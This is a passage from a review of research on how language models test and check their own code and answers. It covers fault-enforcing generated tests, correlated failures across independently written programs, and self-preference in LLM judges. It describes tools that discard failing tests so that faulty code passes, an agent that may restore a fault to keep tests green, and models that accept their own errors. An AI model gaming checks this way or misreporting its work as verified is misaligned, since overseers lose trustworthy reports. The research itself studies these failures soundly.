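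Much of this gain came from more assertions compiling, 76% with the class compared with 49% without it. Among those that compiled, about 70% were accurate with the class and 83% without it. The assertions that compiled without the class may have been for easier cases, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives little evidence that the faulty code made the model's expectations more accurate. Faulty code can also contain correct comments. One of the faulty methods has a comment describing a "deep copy", an independent duplicate of an object, but its code copies references to the original's data. A model could write the right assertion from the comment but not from the code.

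Software that already works can supply expected results too. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied programs that need repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. The expected results came from running the old program on the old version, so the tests could differ only in their inputs. In one part of the study, models including gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, wrote whole repaired programs. Of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs that ran cleanly on a typical input, 52% passed the tests on typical inputs. Adding one unusual input, which the researchers wrote from the update's release notes, cut this to 11%. GPT-5.6-luna, a stronger commercial model, wrote few wrong programs, but they were harder to catch, and the share that passed fell only from 71% to 48% with the extra input.

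In another part of the study, models made repairs by choosing among prepared pieces of code, and they chose test inputs both for their own repairs and for each other's. They did no worse on their own repairs, and the strongest model's inputs worked best whichever model had made the repair. The comparison covered only 21 tasks, and the researchers planned it after seeing the data. Still, it fits the idea that having the same model write the code and the tests is most dangerous when that model also supplies the expected results. If the expected results come from elsewhere, what matters is whether the model can think of an input that exposes a mistake.

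### Tools that keep only passing tests

Many test-writing tools make the problem worse by treating a failing test as a mistake in the test. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) evaluates two such tools on 287 faulty functions from an introductory Python course. CoverAgent discards tests that fail on the current code, while CoverUp has the model repair them. For the faulty circle function, the tools would discard or change a test that expects 5 on the flat triangle, because it fails, and keep a test that expects 13, because it passes.

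CoverAgent discarded 470 tests that correctly exposed a fault, and CoverUp discarded 400. Of CoverAgent's final test suites, 60% passed on the faulty function and failed on a correct one, as did 68% of CoverUp's. CoverUp produced no suite for 196 functions because its repairs failed. GitHub Copilot, which did not filter its tests, exposed the fault in 194 of the 287 functions, and its tests treated the fault as correct behavior in 12. Copilot was also given the code, but these faults were ordinary student mistakes, so its success is consistent with the much lower rates on faults that researchers chose for being hard.

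The tools discard failing tests because a failure doesn't always mean the code is faulty. CoverAgent also discarded 1,296 tests that failed on both the correct function and the faulty one, so only about 27% of its discarded tests had exposed a real fault. For CoverUp, the share was 63%. Someone would have to read each failing test to tell which kind it was, and the tools are meant to save that work. But if a tool keeps only tests that the current code passes, those tests will accept that version even if it is faulty, so their false acceptance rate for it is 100%.

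Tests written to match faulty code can still reveal a later change, but they will also fail when somebody repairs the original fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They put small artificial faults into 145 past changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. The model could see the code before and after each change, but was not told what the change was supposed to do.

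Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the original. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed it, and an ordinary tool would have discarded those because they failed on the faulty code. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a normal call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

Later changes rarely removed the problem. At the end of the recorded history, 83–91% of the tests that had enforced a fault still did so. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. A developer who repairs one of the remaining faults will see a test fail and has to work out that the test is wrong. An agent making the same repair may put the fault back if it has been told to keep all tests passing.

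The study used one small model and artificial faults, some unrealistically simple. It also kept only faults that a model-written test could detect, so it may overstate the share of tests that reveal a fault. However, the acceptance rule would cause the same problem with a stronger model, because a correct test still fails when the code is wrong.

### Why reading the code helped people

An older experiment with human programmers suggests the opposite. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha, John Knight and Timothy Shimeall asked 24 graduate students to write self checks, which are built into a program and run along with it, for an aerospace program. The students had not written the programs they checked, which came from a 1986 experiment on separately written software.

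Each student first wrote checks from the specification alone, then received a program and added more checks after reading its code. Of the 34 checks that caught real errors, only 4 came from the specification alone. The checks also found faults that researchers had missed when they compared the outputs of 28 versions of the program on a million inputs, apparently because a check inside a program can examine intermediate values as well as the final result. But some students wrote much better checks than others, and many checks reported errors that did not exist.

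The order of the work may explain part of the difference between the students and the models. The students had to decide what the program should do before they saw the code, so they had an interpretation to compare it with. The models in the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues received the code together with the description, or before they had written any tests. None of them wrote tests from the description first and then added to them after reading the code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students' procedure would work for a model.

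The students also used the code for a different purpose, to decide what to test. Code shows which calculations are risky, but not what the program should return. Someone who reads the circle function may notice that it divides by the triangle's area and decide to check very flat triangles. They can do this without trusting the code, but if they then copy the function's answer into the test as the expected result, the test will pass even if that answer is wrong. The models seem to have used the code both to choose inputs and to set expected results, since seeing it did not stop their tests from reaching faults but did make them worse at detecting them.

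Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that one cause is how language models produce text, piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything already in the context, including faulty code. This probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Bansal and colleagues tested also had faulty code in their context, and the best of them usually exposed the fault. Those models were stronger and were explicitly told to find a fault, and the two experiments together don't show which difference mattered more.

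One session could read the code and propose test inputs, while another works out the expected results from the task description alone. For the circle, the first might propose a flat triangle because the code divides by the area, and the second would have to find the radius without seeing the formula. This would keep mistakes in the code out of the expected results. It would not help if the task description leads the model to the wrong circle every time, because the second session would then also answer 13.

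## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Two sessions that never see each other's work can still both compute the wrong circle, because both can easily make a mistake at the same step. Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago, when they began commissioning several programs for the same job and comparing the outputs.

In N-version programming, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that ran two versions. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnected if the two outputs stayed too far apart. A disagreement shows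 that at least one program is wrong, but agreement is weak evidence that both are right if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Independent work and independent failure

Advocates of N-version programming hoped that if teams wrote programs without seeing each other's work, the programs would fail independently. Two programs fail independently if learning that one has failed on an input doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it too. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

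Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing programs independently isn't enough to make their failures independent. They imagined the population of all programs that developers might write for a specification, and defined the difficulty of an input x, θ(x), as the proportion of these programs that fail on x. They modeled writing a version as drawing a program at random from this population, so two teams that work independently make two independent draws.

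On a particular input x, one version fails with probability θ(x) and both fail with probability θ(x)². The failures are therefore independent as long as the input stays fixed. In use, however, the inputs vary, so the probabilities that matter are averages over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much θ varies between inputs. The last step rearranges the definition of variance.

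If failures were independent, both versions would fail with probability (E[θ])². The true probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Even programs that rarely fail don't fail independently if they fail on the same difficult inputs.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that when one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other version is likely to fail on it too. Similarly, if one student gets an exam question wrong, another student is more likely to get it wrong, even if neither copied from the other.

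### An example with a few difficult inputs

Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.5 on those and 0.001 on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6% of inputs. Two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.25%. That is about 70 times the 0.0036% expected if the versions failed independently.

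| | One version fails | Both of two fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| With these values of θ | 0.60% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| If failures were independent | 0.60% | 0.0036% | 0.011% |

The difficult inputs are rare, but they cause five-sixths of all failures. So if the first version fails, the second has about a 42% chance of failing on the same input, compared with 0.6% on a random input.

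Difficult inputs also make majority voting less effective. A vote among three versions removes nearly every failure on the easy inputs, but on the difficult ones the majority is wrong half the time, however many versions vote. If θ exceeds 0.5 on an input, most of the population fails on it, so adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

Voting becomes much less effective when some inputs are harder than others, even if none is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input makes more than 10% of versions fail, and the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Five versions would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but because difficulty varies between inputs, it takes seventeen.

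These results are averages over the whole population. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and then comparing their outputs catches every failure. But identifying such a pair requires a separate source of right answers.

### Two different methods

Teams can also work in deliberately different ways, for example by using different programming languages or algorithms. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method has its own population of programs and therefore its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. The probability that a version from each method fails is

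P(both versions fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The circle function is an example of negative covariance. Method A always computes the circle through all three points, which is wrong if the triangle has an angle over 90°. Method B always takes half the longest side as the radius, which is wrong if every angle is under 90°. Each method fails often, but they never fail on the same triangle, so comparing them exposes every error either makes.

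Choosing such a pair on purpose requires knowing where each method fails, and anyone who knew that about the circle could write the correct function. Without that knowledge, getting negative covariance takes a lot of luck. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult for method A and 1% are difficult for method B, with the same values of θ as before, but the two sets only partly overlap.

| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Joint failures, compared with independence |
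|---|---|
| 100% | 70 times as many |
| 50% | 35 times as many |
| 10% | 7 times as many |
| 1% | the same |
| 0% | 0.3 times as many |

The covariance is negative only if fewer than 1% of the inputs that are difficult for A are also difficult for B. This condition is hard to meet if the difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than the method.

Negative dependence occurs in real software. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports measurements on programs that teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote to protect a nuclear reactor. The researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure, because one fault only turned correct 0s into 1s and the other only turned correct 1s into 0s. Other pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts, mostly because of problems in the specification.

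A second development method can also help when the covariance is positive. On average, a version from method A and a version from method B fail together no more often than the mean of the joint failure rates for two A versions and two B versions. But if B is much less reliable than A, two versions from A may still be the better choice. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions and can't assume that they fail independently.

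### The experiment of 1986

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program took a set of radar points, evaluated fifteen conditions, such as whether points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

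Each student's program first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and, for each input, compared 241 output values with those of a reference program that had been tested on several million cases. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of the values differed.

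The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates from the individual failure rates that there would be about 127 joint failures if the programs failed independently, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

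The dependence could be strong. A program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so it is unlikely that the students simply picked them up from the same teachers.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, and forgot that this angle can be either 0° or 180°. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

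About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations, and both may be true. The first is that some parts of a problem may be inherently harder, which is the variation in θ that Eckhardt and Lee described. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. The second is that compilers and tests may catch most of the faults unique to one programmer, leaving a larger share of common ones. If the second is true, ordinary testing improves each program but makes the remaining failures more dependent.

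### The dispute

Advocates of N-version programming objected to the result, which threatened the main argument for the method. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's originators, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the programs were a class assignment, that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, that 200 tests were too few, and that the students had not followed a rigorous development process. Of the 82 faults that teams removed before acceptance in UCLA's own six-program experiment, only one pair was identical.

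*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any failure rate published for the UCLA experiments. Knight and Leveson kept their specification short so that it described what to compute and left the choice of algorithm to the students. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made its programs more alike. Professional experience didn't seem to prevent shared faults either, since a programmer with more than ten years of it made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

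The reply also pointed out that UCLA had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Two programs can fail on the same input because of unrelated faults, so the count could not establish independence. A later NASA study, with Kelly among the researchers, tested 20 programs written through a process close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that failures were independent.

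Bishop, who reviewed the dispute as a third party, accepts the result but explains why the launch program may exaggerate it. Many of the program's conditions are true if any group among up to 100 points satisfies them. If a version wrongly decides that a flat triangle doesn't fit inside a circle, its output is wrong only if no other triangle satisfies the condition. Versions with quite different faults therefore tend to fail on the same inputs, those where no other group of points hides the error. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this masking pushes θ towards zero on most inputs and so increases its variation.

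Masking can't explain all the shared failures, because the NASA programs had little opportunity for it and still failed on the same inputs. Bishop also found that later experiments with stricter development processes had fewer shared faults. The critics were probably right that better development reduces the problem, but their own evidence did not show that it makes failures independent.

Knight and Leveson said their experiment did not show that voting is useless. Across all possible groups of three programs, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.0001%. In the NASA study, the average group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single program. Reliability also varied widely between groups. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable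 than some single programs.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Each configuration wrote one program from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others were missing or crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong answer.

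On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, about 3.7 times the 115 or so expected if the programs failed independently. This ratio understates the dependence, because one very unreliable program failed 10,469 times and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The ratio was much higher within each language. For example, the 17 Rust programs had 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected.

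Failures were still correlated when programs were written in different languages or by different agents. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents.

Most of the faults were in two of the fifteen conditions, which both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, so they would wrongly report that the flat triangle doesn't fit inside a circle of radius 6. An ambiguous rule for comparing angles caused a smaller group of failures.

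The published counts suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If so, θ was close to 0.4 on those inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, which explains how so many programs with the same fault passed.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs, and the groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. One very unreliable program accounts for more than half of the 387, and two better programs can outvote it. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures.

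Voting protects well against one bad program but poorly against a mistake that several programs share. A group that contained two programs with the circle mistake repeated it. Although 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each.

The experiment used one specification and one program from each configuration, and it has the same masking as in 1986. Ron and colleagues also note that the models' training data overlap. The experiment can't show how much of the dependence comes from this overlap and how much from the difficulty of the geometry, although students with no training data in common also had trouble with the geometry.

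### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on many more tasks, 224 programming-contest problems to be solved in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. One of the three prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests, including edge cases such as the largest allowed input.

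If two faulty programs fail independently, and one fails F₁ of T tests while the other fails F₂, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share about 1.2 failures. On average, 66% of the pairs of faulty programs shared significantly more failures than expected from independent failures on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases.

The prediction treats every test as equally difficult, so the excess includes any variation in θ between tests. The excess doesn't show that two programs contain the same mistake. To check for shared mistakes, the researchers read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on where the values lay in it.

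Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much voting improved reliability, compared with how much it would have if failures were independent. A score of 1 means that voting achieved the full improvement, and 0 means that it didn't help.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
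| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt included an instruction to take an unusual approach. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS-120B alone. If one model is clearly stronger than the others, including their votes can lower reliability.

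The study left out the largest commercial models and used moderately difficult problems, on which models make enough mistakes to compare. Stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. But repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same problems, and a self-check depends on such attempts.

### A second solution by the same model

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to a self-check in which a model solves the task again in a fresh context. The population is every solution the model might write for that task, and θ(x) is the probability that one of its attempts fails on x. Both solutions are drawn from this population, so they have the same θ.

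If the first solution fails on an input, the second also fails on it with probability E[θ²]/E[θ]. On such inputs, this is the highest possible false acceptance rate for a check that compares the two outputs. The rate is lower if two wrong outputs sometimes differ, because the check then gives a warning. Two programs with the circle mistake both return 13 for the flat triangle, so the check accepts the wrong answer.

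The more often the model makes a particular error, the less likely the check is to catch it. A second attempt exposes the mistake 95% of the time if the model confuses the two circles in 5% of its attempts, but only 5% of the time if it confuses them in 95% of its attempts.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that engineers could hardly ever estimate θ, the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input, because they would need many separately written versions. A language model makes it practical to write a hundred versions, but counting the failures also requires knowing the right answers. If 98 of 100 programs return 13, their agreement alone doesn't show whether 13 is correct, so θ on that input could be about 0.02 or about 0.98.

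A second model has its own difficulty function, so Littlewood and Miller's formula applies to it. The experiments with agents and contest problems suggest that the covariance between different models' difficulty functions is usually positive, which makes a second model a better check than a second attempt by the same model, but far from an independent one.

The same model could also solve the task by a method that avoids the risky step, such as the slow grid search for the circle's centre. This would show that 13 is wrong for the flat triangle, unless the model had misread the task and made the grid search look for the wrong circle too.

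## Whether a model can review its own answers

A model can also review an answer by reading it, without running a test or solving the task again. If it reviews the faulty circle function this way, it may notice the mistake or approve the code.

A model may approve its own wrong code for several reasons. It may approve most of what it reads, whoever wrote it. The mistake may be so hard to spot that most reviewers would miss it. Or the model may be worse at spotting its own mistakes than similar mistakes by others. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A stricter reviewer would help with leniency, and a more capable one would help with hard mistakes. Only a particular weakness at spotting its own mistakes is a reason to have a different model of equal ability do the review.

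### Lenient reviewers and hard questions

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A pass from that model multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.838/0.336, or about 2.5. AceMath-7B-RM, a stricter verifier that scores mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, so its pass multiplies the odds by about 30. However, researchers had made those wrong answers by corrupting solutions, and the verifier might accept a larger share of genuine errors.

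Some questions are hard for every reviewer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. With *n* judges and an average correlation φ, the effective number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ), which is 2.2 for this panel. A hundred judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. The judges also tended to choose the label "contradiction" too often, which accounted for about half of their mistakes on the 51 items.

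A model can seem to prefer its own answers when the question is just hard for it. If it gets a question wrong, it is probably also bad at judging answers to that question, including other models' answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. The model chooses between its own inferior answer and a better one, then between another model's inferior answer to the same question and the same better one. Self-preference is measured as how much more often it picks its own inferior answer than the other model's. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

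On a reading-comprehension test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 33.5% of its vote, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. But self-preference didn't always disappear. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave its own inferior answers only 22.3% of its vote, but that was 11.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model gave its own inferior answers 49.8% and other models' about the same, so it was probably guessing. Other language models labelled the AlpacaEval answers as inferior, so those labels may contain errors too.

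### Isolating the own-error effect

Jin and colleagues' study of medical images separates the three explanations most clearly, because all six models judged the same 20,394 wrong answers, their own included. Simply comparing acceptance rates would mislead. A lenient judge accepts many of its own errors because it accepts many of everyone's, and a model that makes subtle errors will find them hard to catch, as will the other judges. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that combines fixed effects for known categories with random effects for individual questions:

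log-odds(accept) = judge + author + dataset + own answer + question effects

The judge term measures how lenient each judge is towards wrong answers. The author term measures how readily judges accept each model's wrong answers. The question effects allow some questions and inputs to produce more false acceptances than others, and a particular judge to have trouble with a particular question. The own-answer term applies only when a model judges its own answer, so it captures whatever the other terms leave unexplained in those cases. For Qwen3-VL-8B this term is about 1.15, which multiplies the odds that it accepts its own wrong answer by e^1.15, or about 3.2.

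The odds ratios in the table come from this analysis. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment with 1,200 answers, half of them right, and show how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than those of other models.

| Model | Odds ratio for its own errors | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
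| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

Every model favoured its own answers even when they were right, so part of the own-error effect is a general preference. On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). But the models varied widely, and no single model showed a significant difference in the corresponding comparison of odds ratios. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, favoured its right and wrong answers about equally.

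A general preference also makes a pass less informative. If a reviewer passes 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.6. If the preference adds 13 points to both rates, the factor falls to about 1.5.

Models also prefer their own output in other settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own answers to medical questions an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, though this average covered both good and bad answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias when the judge recognised an output as its own. Nobody told the judges in the medical-image study who had written each answer, but they could still have recognised the style.

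### Repeating the mistake without seeing it

Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the models often made the same mistake again when they couldn't see their first answer. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, Jin and colleagues asked the same model the question again in a fresh context. Only 125 of the new answers (8%) were right, and 1,138 (76%) repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

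A check that accepts an answer when a second attempt agrees with it passed more wrong answers than an ordinary review did on all five datasets. On SLAKE, its false acceptance rate was 95%, compared with 68% for the review. Hiding the first answer during the second attempt prevents the model from simply agreeing with it, but doesn't help if the model misreads the image the same way again.

Asking the model a narrower question worked better. In MirageCheck, a method from Jin and colleagues, the model first produces a rival answer without seeing the original. It then writes a neutral question about the visual detail that would distinguish the two answers. In a fresh context, it answers that question from the image, without seeing either answer. Finally, it decides which answer the observation supports, without knowing which was the original.

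Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, MirageCheck's narrower question reduced false acceptance from about 73% to 40%, but the published averages imply that false rejection rose from about 16% to 38%. The narrower question clearly helped, though a pass was still weak evidence that an answer was correct. A pass from MirageCheck would raise confidence from 50% to about 61%, compared with about 54% for a pass from the ordinary review.

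Another experiment suggests why the choice of question matters. Five models judged statements about whether a marked region was to the left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. With no extra information, they gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when they were told the region's true position along the relevant axis, which could show that a statement was wrong. It fell to 44% when they were told the true position along the other axis, which could not show this.

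For the circle function, a reviewer could ask whether all three points lie on the circle that the function returned. They do for the flat triangle, but that doesn't show that the function used the right circle. It is more useful to ask whether the third point lies inside the circle whose diameter is the longest side. It does, so a circle of radius 5 contains all three points and the answer of 13 is wrong.

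### Self-correction since 2023

In 2023, researchers proposed methods such as Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, summarises two 2024 papers on the weaknesses of this approach in reasoning tasks. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models gave less accurate answers after trying to correct themselves without outside feedback. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues attributed such failures to models' difficulty in finding the error.

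Small image models still had this problem in 2026. When Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of review and revision, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the model had accepted them.

A model may miss an error because it doesn't know enough to recognise it, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by presenting identical errors in two ways. In one version, the error appeared in the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own response and let the model continue from there. For example, the response might already contain the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The blind spot is the share of the model's success that disappears when the error is in its own response:

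blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in own response) / P(right final answer | error in user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own response, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in its correction rate. The average blind spot for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

The models had not made these errors themselves. Tsui took them from edited solutions, from another collection of model-written solutions, and from simple mistakes added to trivial questions. The 64.5% therefore measures the effect of where an error appears, and doesn't measure what share of its own errors a model would miss in a review. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models therefore knew enough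 to catch at least that share. The rest may have been beyond their ability, or they may have had the knowledge and not used it.

Newer reasoning models are much better at recovering from errors partway through a response. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes much of the difference to training data that includes mistakes and their corrections.

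This improvement happens mostly before the model reaches an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found an average of 19.1 checks of individual steps and 6.1 checks of the finished answer in each reasoning record. When a check of a step led to a correction, the new step was more likely to be right. Earlier studies that the paper cites found that most checks of the finished answer restate it, whether or not it is right. Coding and command-line agents check their work almost every time, but *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that many wrong results still pass these checks.

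A separate review can still catch things that a model overlooks while solving. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested models on 108 tax cases containing contradictory facts. While solving the cases, the four most accurate models declined to answer because of the contradiction at most 15% of the time. When told to look for contradictions, models detected 75–83% of them and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of sound cases. The reviewers knew what kind of fault to look for, and the fault was in the question, so the result doesn't show that they could find their own misunderstandings as easily.

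### The same conversation or a fresh context

If the position of an error affects whether a model notices it, reviewing the answer in a new session should help. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code for real software issues and then rate whether it was correct. They used tests to determine which code was correct, and AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct from incorrect code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct piece of code is rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

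| Where the model rated its own code | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same response as the code | 0.89 |

Ratings rose more for incorrect code than for correct code, which made the two harder to tell apart. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably remove the bias. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when the researchers placed another model's work in the conversation as if the reviewing model had written it. The bias seems to depend both on the conversation and on the model having actually written the code.

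Song found a much smaller difference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and then added five deliberate errors to each in separate sessions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. Reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1% and reviews in a fresh context 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, significantly below the fresh review.

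The two experiments may differ because of how the errors arose. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the code contained mistakes the model had made while trying to solve the task. In Song's, the same model had inserted the errors on purpose, so it could find them without recognising that it had misunderstood something. Also, only the reviewers in the original conversation could see the request, not those in the fresh context, so the comparison changed two things at once.

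A fresh context takes little effort to set up and seems worth using, but it doesn't remove the own-error effect. Jin and colleagues used a fresh context for every review, and all six models still accepted their own errors more readily.

### A different model

A second reviewer is useful if it finds errors that the first one missed. Song compared pairs of reviews on the 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the material, together found 64 errors (42.7%). One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%), significantly more.

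GPT-5.4 may have done better because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer. Song could only partly separate these explanations. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%, lower than the original model's own reviews. GPT-5.4 scored much higher than the original model on documents (42.1% compared with 24.5%) but slightly lower on code (37.2% compared with 40.7%).

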